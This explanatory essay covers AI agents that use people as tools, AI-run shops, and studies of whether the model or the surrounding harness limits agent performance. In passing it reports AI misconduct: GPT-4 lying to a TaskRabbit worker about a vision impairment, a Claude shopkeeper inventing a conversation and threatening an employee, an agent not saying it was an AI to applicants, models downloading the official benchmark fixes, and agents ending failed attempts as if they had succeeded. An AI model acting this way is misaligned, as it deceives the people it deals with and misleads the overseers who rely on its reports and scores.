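The stronger argument for two models is that a controller has to respond faster than a planner. A controller that sends 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each. Vision-language-action models ease the problem by producing several movements at once, but they still have to be fairly small and quick, while a planner benefits from being large and reasoning at length. A robot that may lose its internet connection also needs a controller that fits on its own hardware, which is why DeepMind makes a separate version of its action model that runs on the robot.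 Faster chips would weaken this argument, but the difference in size might well persist if they also let developers run larger planners.

One possible compromise is to train a single set of weights for both jobs and run two copies, one that revises the plan every few seconds and one that produces movements in between. This would be one model in the sense that it needs no separately trained specialist model. The system would still need a harness to pass instructions and camera images between the copies, and software in the motors to turn each command into the right current.

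Physical safety, like an agent's permissions, shouldn't depend on the model alone. DeepMind's planner can stop a humanoid when a person comes too close, but DeepMind also relies on conventional systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. A simple circuit that cuts the power when something touches the robot's arm works even if the model has mistaken a person for a reflection.

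## What does it mean for a person to be one of the agent's tools?

An agent that can't load a dishwasher through a robot can ask someone in the kitchen to do it. The harness handles this like any other tool call, but sends a message to a person instead of a search query. HumanLayer's *Human as Tool*, the documentation of a product for building such calls, describes three steps: create the request, halt the agent until the person responds, and pass the response back to the model. The request can be sent by Slack, email, text message or WhatsApp.

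The documentation of LangChain, a widely used software library for building agents, gives an example. A user asks for the surname of a friend called Eric. The model writes that it doesn't know and should ask a human, then calls the human tool with the question "What is Eric's surname?" The person types "Zhu", the harness adds this to the history as an observation, and the model gives its answer. The model could not have worked out the name by reasoning, and it probably couldn't have found it with a search engine.

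A second example on the same page goes less smoothly. The agent has to attribute a quotation and asks the person for help. The person types "vini vidi vici", the model sends back the corrected spelling, and the person replies, "oh who said it". The model then uses a search engine and finds that it was Julius Caesar. Unlike a calculator, which returns a number or an error message, a person may reply with a question, misunderstand, refuse, or answer the next day.

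### Being asked and being in charge

People also set an agent's goals, approve its actions and shut it down. These roles differ from being a tool, even when the messages look the same. In the January 2026 forum post *When do we expose "Humans as Tools"*, vedmakk notes that a "human in the loop" usually holds control by verifying or approving something. A person who serves as a tool is only a dependency, something the agent needs in order to continue.

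An agent that needs a person's approval has to wait if the person doesn't respond, whereas one that uses the person only for advice can ask someone else or go ahead on its best guess. For example, if a company's software requires a manager to approve each payment and the manager is on holiday, no money leaves the account. The harness can enforce an approval step whatever the model outputs, but a tool called "ask for approval" does not guarantee approval if the model decides when to use it.

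One person can have both roles. LangChain's user set the task and presumably also typed in Eric's surname.

### From Mechanical Turk to language models

Programs were calling people long before language models could. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where software could post small paid tasks, such as labelling a picture, and collect the answers. TurKit (2010), by Greg Little and colleagues, let programmers call Mechanical Turk workers from inside an ordinary program. The program could have one worker improve a paragraph, have others vote on whether the new version was better, and repeat. Because answers cost money and took time, TurKit stored them, so programmers could rerun a crashed program without paying for the same answers again. VizWiz, also from 2010, let blind people photograph something and ask a question about it, which workers answered in nearly real time.

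Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Tool* that these systems typically followed a fixed structure or an outside controller's instructions. A programmer had decided in advance when to call people and what to ask them. LangChain's "human" tool, which appeared in 2023, left both decisions to the model. The justification in its documentation is that "Human are AGI so they can certainly be used as a tool".

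### The Human Tool study

According to one reply to vedmakk's post, a model would need three abilities to use a person as a tool well. It would need to know what it doesn't know, know who is likely to know it, and ask in a way that someone with limited attention can answer. Tang and colleagues built a system designed to do all three.

Their system gives the model a profile of each person under three headings. Capabilities include creativity, judgement and the ability to act in the physical world. Information covers expertise, private facts and preferences. Authority specifies which decisions the person must approve and what the agent may do with their data. The model, GPT-4o, breaks the task into subtasks and calls on the person for those that need their capabilities, information or authority. It is also instructed in how to talk to people, for example by stating the goal first, guiding them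 step by step and keeping a friendly tone.

The researchers tested the system on 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips within a budget and other constraints, and half wrote story outlines. Each participant did two comparable 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary assistant that used the same model but let the participant lead. The order varied between participants.

| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Human Tool |
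|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans (%) | 72.7 | 86.7 |
| Quality of story outlines, scored by a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Share of story comparisons won, judged by 20 people | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Mental effort reported for stories (lower is better) | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Reported effort also fell for travel planning, but by too little to rule out chance.

The agent called its own users as tools, so both conditions included a person. The study therefore compares two ways of dividing the work and doesn't measure what an agent gains from having human help. Human Tool also guided people through the task and talked to them differently, and either difference could explain part of the improvement. Some participants said they felt "carried along", which is a drawback if the person is supposed to monitor the agent.

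Still, how the work is divided may matter a great deal. Tang and colleagues started from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which found that combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better on their own and to worsen them when the AI was better. The same problem arose when language models supervised a robot arm's controller. A partner who can overrule every decision may spoil good decisions more often than they correct bad ones. One way to avoid this is to call on people only for what they do better than the AI.

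### When is a call worth the money?

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, the model is right with probability $p$, and a person who charges $c$ is right with probability $q$. Calling the person changes the expected result by

$$(q - p)\,L - c$$

Suppose a wrong answer costs $200, and a person who is right 95 percent of the time charges $30 to answer. Whether the agent should ask the person depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, its errors cost $60 on average, compared with $10 for the person's. Asking the person saves $50, which is more than the $30 fee. If the model is right 85 percent of the time, asking saves only $20, which is less than the fee. The break-even accuracy for the model is $q - c/L$, where $q$ is the person's accuracy, $c$ is the fee and $L$ is the cost of a wrong answer. Here it is 80 percent.

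The agent needs to know $p$ for the case in front of it, though, and an average can mislead. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent on one half of its cases and 65 percent on the other. Calling the person every time gains nothing on average, and neither does never calling. If the model can tell the halves apart and calls only on the hard ones, it gains $30 on each of those, or $15 per case overall. All the benefit comes from recognising when it is likely to be wrong. (This assumes that the person is right 95 percent of the time on the hard cases too, which may be optimistic.)

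Delay also affects whether calling the person is worthwhile. If waiting costs another $15, the break-even point drops to 72.5 percent, and the call at 70 percent is barely worthwhile. A robot that is losing its balance has no time to wait for a person.

Some calls to a person don't fit the formula because their purpose isn't accuracy. A hospital may want a doctor to be answerable to the patient for a prescription even if the model makes fewer mistakes. The formula also leaves out the harm a wrong answer may do to anyone other than whoever runs the agent.

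### Agents that hire people

The best-known early case comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI's report on the model describes how the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit testing it for dangerous abilities, had it try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason aloud, and it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher gave the model a good deal of help by carrying out its actions in the browser, so the case is better evidence that GPT-4 would deceive a person it needed than that it could hire one by itself.

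Three years later, in February 2026, RentAHuman opened as a marketplace where agents can search for workers, post tasks and arrange payment through software, including through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, describes the idea on a page of the start-up investor Y Combinator as "turning humans into API's endpoints", meaning addresses that a program can call. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles.

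It is much less clear how many of the employers are agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks listed on February 20 and found that 99 (32.7 percent) had arrived through MCP or another programming interface. But people can use those interfaces too, and agents can use the website. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that of 779 tasks collected on May 31, 676 were labeled "human" and 72 had a label meaning agent or bot. The two counts don't show a decline in the share of tasks posted by agents, because the labels are unreliable. In the February sample, all 99 tasks that had arrived through a programming interface were also labeled "human".

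Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. One task paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The employer was an artist who wanted to try the site.

There are also far more people willing to work than there is work. The 303 tasks in February had attracted 50,953 applications, and requesters had cancelled more than half of the tasks in the May sample. So agents can now hire strangers easily, but there isn't much evidence that they do so often.

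Nearly half of the May tasks (48.5 percent) required someone to act in the physical world. Many also included requests for evidence: photos in 37.1 percent and proof of the worker's identity in 30.9 percent. An agent has reason to ask because, without a camera on the spot, it can't tell whether anyone delivered a parcel. But the worker gives up some privacy by providing this evidence, which the advertised price doesn't reflect.

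### Working for an AI manager

In AI-run shops, people work with an agent every day. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices, and could message Andon Labs employees to ask them to fill the fridge. It once invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, the model threatened to look for other restocking services.

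In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a real shop in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, and made some offers after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Sometimes it didn't say it was an AI unless the applicant asked.

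Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna just gave warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs reminded it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. They reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, making this worker the first to lose a job on Luna's advice.

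Mona, another Andon Labs agent, relied on the staff of a café in Stockholm for common sense. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

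Mona hadn't asked anyone whether the eggs were a good idea. An agent asks for help only if something in its context window suggests that it should, and here nothing did. The staff were useful because they spoke up without being called, which a tool doesn't do. A system that accepts human input only in reply to its own requests would miss what they said.

### Does human help make the claim empty?

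LangChain's joke about humans being AGI points to a difficulty in calling such a system generally intelligent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task people can routinely perform. A program a few lines long could forward every request to a team of capable people and return their answers. Together, the program and the team could do whatever the team can, but the program would have no intelligence.

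Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider whether general intelligence could first appear in a network of limited agents. They concede that including people in the network arguably trivialises the idea, and say that what matters is how much the people do and decide. If the agents give people only narrow, specialised tasks or physical ones, and alone set the objectives and coordinate the work, the system still counts as general intelligence "in a weaker sense".

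This rightly rules out the forwarding program, but it would include a system that designs a series of chemistry experiments, pays someone to mix the samples, and interprets the results.

But a narrowly defined task can still leave all the thinking to the person who does it. "Which of these two plans should we follow?" takes one word to answer, yet whoever answers has made the decision. A system that asks hundreds of such questions could pass off a great deal of human judgement as its own. One way to check for this is to replace the people with others who follow instructions exactly and volunteer nothing. If the work gets much worse, the system was relying on the original people's judgement. Mona's café would do badly on this test. Another test is to keep the people and replace the language model with a simple script. If the results hardly change, the model wasn't contributing much.

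The condition about objectives is harder to accept as it stands. If "objectives" means final goals, hardly any existing system meets the condition. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, and users tell coding agents which bug to fix. Choosing the final goal also doesn't seem relevant to intelligence, since employees work towards goals that someone else chose. It matters for control, but intelligence has more to do with who turns the goal into a plan and revises the plan when it fails.

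It also depends on which missing ability the people provide.

| What people supply | Example | Does it weaken a claim of general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and senses | Filling the office fridge | Only if the definition includes physical tasks |
| Private facts | Eric's surname | No, because no amount of intelligence would reveal them |
| Memory | Reminding Luna of its attendance policy | Yes |
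| Common sense | Explaining what happens to the eggs | Yes |
| Legal standing | Signing the shop's lease | No, because the obstacle is the law |

If general intelligence means the ability to do cognitive tasks, needing someone else's hands doesn't count against an agent, just as paralysis doesn't count against a person's intelligence. On the broader definition that Tomašev and colleagues use, people hired for physical work do supply an ability the agent lacks, so "weaker sense" seems a fair description. Needing people to notice obvious mistakes in its plans would count against an agent on either definition, and the AI-run shops of 2026 were often closer to needing that kind of help.

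### Who answers for the plan?

Responsibility is fairly clear in Luna's shop. Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the staff with guaranteed pay, and its people made the final decision on the dismissal. The Next Web remarks that the harder case will come when no person or company is responsible for the agent.

When an agent hires a worker through a marketplace and something goes wrong, the agent's operator, the company that made the model, the marketplace and the worker may each have contributed a small part. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists as an open question who is liable when an agent's instructions to a worker are unlawful or dangerous. The operator seems the natural first candidate because it chose the agent's goal and tools, but it may not have foreseen what the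 agent would ask a stranger to do.

The worker is usually in the worst position to judge whether a task is harmful. Pérez Colomé describes a task in Porto that paid €9 for a video of the worker walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes. The listing gave no reason, and somebody did it. The task may well have been harmless, but the worker had no way to tell whether the video was for an art project or preparations for a crime. Asking doesn't necessarily help, as the TaskRabbit worker found in 2023.

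People can already hide a plan by dividing it among helpers who each know only their own part. Normally, at least one person still knows the whole plan and can have second thoughts, refuse to go on, or testify about it later. If an agent made the plan, there may be no person who knows all of it.

Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using RentAHuman for fraud and other abuse, but only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond what their operators had approved. They wrote seven simple rules for screening listings, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with one false alarm. The rules will probably do worse on new listings, because they were written after the same 303 had been labelled by hand. Rules applied to one listing at a time would also miss a set of tasks that are harmless separately but dangerous together, a problem the survey also raises.

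A marketplace could compare all the tasks from one account, but an agent might use several accounts or marketplaces. The harness has the fullest record, since every request to every worker passes through it. An honest operator can have someone review that log before the agent hires anyone. If the operator is planning the crime, however, the operator also controls the log, so the marketplace has to infer the plan from the tasks it can see.

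## Is the bottleneck the model or the software around it?

Luna, the agent that managed a shop in San Francisco, lost track of its own attendance policy for months. A stronger model might have searched its records, and a better harness might have put the policy into the context window every morning. Since either change could have solved the problem, the failure alone doesn't show whether the model or the harness was at fault.

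Researchers test this by changing either the model or the software around it, called the harness, and keeping the other fixed. Their results look contradictory, because a different harness changes the score by less than 2 points in some studies and by more than 40 in others. If the large effects are typical, better models alone won't get very far, whereas small effects would suggest that the harness may need to do little more than connect the model to its tools.

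### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in what people know about a task. Building in knowledge usually helps at first, so researchers keep doing it. In chess, one of his examples, Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

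End-to-end training, in which all parts of a system learn together from the final result, has produced some of the clearest gains. Parts built separately can each do well by their own measure and still work badly together. Google's older translation system combined separately built parts, including a table of matching phrases. In 2016 Google reported that a single neural network trained on whole sentence pairs made 60 percent fewer errors on average than the older system in a test with simple sentences.

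Agents seem to be going the same way. AutoGPT, a popular agent program of 2023, made the model fill in fields at every step for its reasoning, its plan and its criticism of the plan. In the latest phase of agent design that Guo and colleagues describe, developers train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model's weights. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicted this shift of control into the learned part.

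However, Sutton's argument is compatible with putting software around a model. He named two methods that make good use of computation, learning and search, and search usually runs in ordinary software outside the network. For example, the neural network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) had a rating of 3,055 on its own. Adding a handwritten search procedure that used the same network to explore possible moves raised the rating to 5,185. By the standard formula for such ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

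A harness that lets a model try something, test it and try again is also a way to use more computation, but one with written instructions for each step of an expense claim is closer to the kind of method Sutton expected to lose out.

### How a harness can hide ability

The opposing case rests on models that do badly because of the software they run in. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, places a model in unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent, although it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

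OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this failure to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not its plans and deductions, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

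OpenAI's researchers turned on two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, which the official harness had discarded after each step, and the other summarizes old history instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The weights were the same, and neither setting contained information about the games.

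ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, replied that it uses a standard approach without settings specific to any provider so that comparisons stay fair, as The Decoder reported. It now publishes both kinds of result. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted one, the harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compressing history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two at different levels of reasoning effort:

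| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra scored far higher in the adapted setup with no extended reasoning than in the standard setup with the maximum. More effort mostly helped in the standard setup, where the model had to rebuild its understanding each turn. Oddly, low effort did worse than none, perhaps because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its notes, which are kept. At maximum effort, the adapted setup also cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

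GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, scored 100 percent in the adapted setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Its standard score was 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Whether the missing 30 points count as hidden ability depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize says the two setups test different things. The adapted setup shows what the model can do when its reasoning is kept. The standard setup also tests whether the model can decide what to write down for later, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Newer models do this much better. In the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent. Even on the benchmark best known for its harness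 problem, the change of model from July to September raised the score more than the adapted setup did.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let the model run code. The model wrote its own software for each game. In one maze game, it built a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. In the past, a person would have had to build such parts into the harness. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint work of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested had no code interpreter.

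### Comparing harnesses with an unchanged rerun

An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. If it then succeeds in a new harness, that success could easily be luck. A fair test has to show that changing the harness makes more difference than running the agent again in the same one.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) makes this comparison with seven models and three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products, with long instructions, special tools for reading and editing files, and automatic compression of the history. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else, and an attempt ends if the history outgrows the context window. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software with tests that check whether a repair works. Liu and Han blocked internet access because DeepSeek and Qwen models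 had downloaded the official fix in 71 percent of attempts in early runs.

The table gives the average number of tasks passed per run out of the 45 hardest, those rated as taking more than an hour. Seventeen of the 21 combinations had two or three runs, and the other four had one. (Technical faults removed one or two tasks from two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs, so the table scales those runs up to 45.)

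| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20.5 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.9 | 17.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 |

In individual runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 tasks whatever the harness, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 10 to 15. Claude Opus 5.5 in its worst harness therefore passed more than twice as many tasks as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in its best. No harness was generally better than the others. Each came first with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

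Liu and Han also counted how often a task's result flipped between pass and fail. At the median, 13 percent of results flipped when they repeated a run unchanged, 13 percent when they changed the harness, and 26 percent when they changed the model.

These rates are less sensitive to a harness's quality than they might appear. Let $p$ be the chance that a model solves a task in one harness and $q$ its chance in another. The chance that two runs disagree is

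$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[\,p(1-p) + q(1-q)\,\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The bracketed term is the average flip rate of reruns within the two harnesses, so changing the harness adds only $(p-q)^2$. A harness that raised the chance of success on every task by 10 points, a worthwhile gain, would add just 1 point to the flip rate. Equal flip rates are good evidence against large effects on individual tasks, but a modest improvement across all tasks could go unnoticed.

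We can't settle this from the passes on the 45 tasks either, because two runs typically disagree on about six of them. Even if all six favoured the same harness, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or 3.1 percent, which only just meets the usual 5 percent standard.

Liu and Han therefore ran four of the models on another 445 tasks from the same benchmark. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, so the extra text produced no detectable improvement on average.

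Even with 445 tasks, a single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another on the first run. On the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

### The exceptions

Some harnesses did affect results, but the effects were specific to particular pairings of model and harness. On the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. The likely cause is a limit on the length of one response. When the model hit its limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted it to continue. OpenCode ended the attempt instead. This happened 34 times, and 33 of those attempts failed. Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, and passes rose from 86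 to 99 out of 146. The increase supports this explanation but could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

When both ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 points on the larger set. A programmer choosing between these harnesses would need results for the model they plan to use, on tasks similar to their own.

Costs varied more between harnesses than success rates did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8 percent more per attempt than the cheapest. A simpler harness wasn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, which had the shortest instructions, and 104 in Claude Code. Because each step sends the history again, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

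Liu and Han also cite a study that tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model. Scores did not improve significantly, while the number of tokens nearly doubled. All this suggests that competence comes mainly from the model, at least for software repair in harnesses that already work.

### When the models are closely matched

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They claim that when leading models of similar ability work on long tasks, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. Their evidence includes results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of the problems in one harness and 34 percent in another. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 percent, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly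 48 points.

They propose dividing the variance in scores into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}_H[B]\big) + \mathrm{Var}_H\big(\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big) + \text{interaction}$$

Here $B$ is the score, $M$ the model and $H$ the harness. The first term measures how much models differ after averaging over harnesses, and the second measures how much harnesses differ after averaging over models. The interaction term covers effects that depend on which model is paired with which harness, such as OpenCode working poorly with Qwen3.8-27B.

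If we apply this formula to the averages in the table of Liu and Han's results, the model accounts for about 96 percent of the variance. But the table includes one model far above the others and one far below. Among the four models that average between 19 and 24 tasks, the model's share is only about 57 percent. Most of the rest comes from interaction between model and harness and from chance differences between runs, which this calculation can't separate. The ranking of these four also depends on the harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes first in OpenCode and third in mini-SWE-agent.

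So part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. When two models are nearly equal, choosing a suitable harness may help as much as choosing the better model. The model matters far more in explaining why agents can do so much more than they could two years ago, because that comparison is between very unequal models.

The results of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) suggest that the bottleneck is the model. According to Liu and Han's summary, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0 percent of tasks in Codex, 23.0 percent in the benchmark's own harness and 20.7 percent in Cursor. Most of the results come from single runs, so chance may explain part of these small gaps. On the hardest 38 of the 160 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed no more than 2.6 percent in any of the three harnesses,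 so changing the harness did little to make up for what the model lacked.

### Does a stronger model need the harness less?

The answer can change with the scoring rule. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. A program checked several required parts of each result, such as an updated spreadsheet and a report that matched it. The mean score gives partial credit, while the full-credit rate counts only tasks where every part was right. The table shows the lowest and highest result across harnesses for four of the models.

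| Model | Mean score | Gap | Full-credit rate (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5–73.1 | 6.6 | 23.0–32.1 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8–70.3 | 8.5 | 22.3–35.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2–59.6 | 7.4 | 21.5–26.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9–65.1 | 39.2 | 17.2–33.2 | 16.1 |

Models with higher average scores generally varied less in mean score between harnesses. This pattern did not hold for full-credit rates, where GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the ten models on average, varied more than Gemma-4-31B, the second weakest. A strong model may get most of a task right in any harness but still miss full credit because of a small omission. In a task that required collecting application documents, GPT-5.6 Luna received the same information in two harnesses, but in one of them it downloaded only a revised résumé, recorded another document as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary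 reminder. It later checked the files it had selected without noticing the omission.

Matching harnesses to models improved results only slightly. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for all models, this raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points and hardly changed the mean score. The gap between the best and worst harness in a results table is therefore a poor guide to how much a user will gain by switching.

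### Why the studies disagree

A harness's benchmark score depends partly on its adapter, the software that passes it the task and collects its result. In a study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. Anyone who compared it with other harnesses using the minimal adapter would have wrongly blamed the harness for the 54-point difference.

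**Single runs.** If reruns flip a share $f$ of results on $n$ tasks, the standard deviation of a pass rate from run to run is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}$$

assuming that tasks succeed or fail independently. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once. Suppose their agents' full-credit results flipped as often as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, 13 percent of the time. The standard deviation for 274 tasks would be 1.5 points. Seven identical harnesses would then show a gap of about 4 points between the luckiest and the unluckiest. The 5.1-point gap for Gemma-4-31B could be mostly chance, but the 13.5 points for GLM-5.3 are too many.

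Partial credit tends to make scores steadier. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), graders scored each of 100 investment-banking tasks on about 150 criteria, and scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points. Repeating runs is expensive but feasible. *When Agents Fail* (2026), for example, schedules four attempts at every task for each pairing of model and harness.

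Zhang and colleagues report gaps of 34 points and more, which chance can't explain. One of the two harnesses, SWE-agent, was built for software repair, and the other, HAL Generalist, for many kinds of task. The gaps probably show what happens when a harness suits the job badly, so they don't help determine which of several suitable harnesses is best.

**Weak models.** *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. In 127 of 357 attempts, the agent produced none of the required files, and 85 of those attempts still ended as if they had succeeded. The agent produced none of the files in 6 percent of attempts with Mingbird, a harness Wang and Huang designed for small models, and in 69 percent with mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent relies on the model to handle a command line by itself,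 which was reasonable for Claude Opus 5.5 but not for these smaller models.

Mingbird's most visible feature is a set of checks that run before the harness accepts a model's signal that a task is finished. Turning them off made little measurable difference to the score. Removing a simple rule that blocks repeated actions lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harness has to keep a very weak model from getting stuck in loops, which may rarely happen to a stronger one.

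But Wang and Huang cite one study of three harnesses in which the most capable model gained the most on harder tasks, and another in which stronger models gained less on software repairs but more on open-ended work. Their own results don't settle whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size.

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on unusual tasks, giving them between 2 and 12 hours to improve working programs that were slow or otherwise poor. On 25 of these tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 out of 1 in a harness called pi-mono and 0.64 in a modified mini-SWE-agent. Models in the original mini-SWE-agent had tended to submit too early, so Xu and colleagues told them to keep optimising rather than submit the first version that passed. Kimi K2.6 then spent about five times as much per attempt ($2.05 against $0.40).

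This is a large effect, but much of it may come from persistence and the extra spending. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored 0.50 in pi-mono, the best of the four models tested there, and gained nothing from the modified harness over the benchmark's default one. A model doing an ordinary software repair can usually stop once the tests pass, but AutoLab rewards every further improvement, so the score depends heavily on when the harness lets the model stop.

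### Models trained for one harness

Fine-tuning can also teach a model habits that suit one harness but don't transfer to another. In a study that Liu and Han cite, models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less.

On Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B repeatedly called a tool named "read" or "read_file" in a harness called Goose, which has no such tool. It made no such mistakes in OpenCode, which has a file-reading tool with the expected name. Other models in Goose opened the same files from the command line. The problem was therefore partly that the harness lacked a common tool and partly that the model didn't find another way to read the files.

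ARC-AGI-3's standard setup may have put GPT-5.6 Sol at a similar disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the history, so a harness that deletes this reasoning runs them under conditions unlike their training. A model that scores well in its developer's harness may therefore do worse in someone else's.

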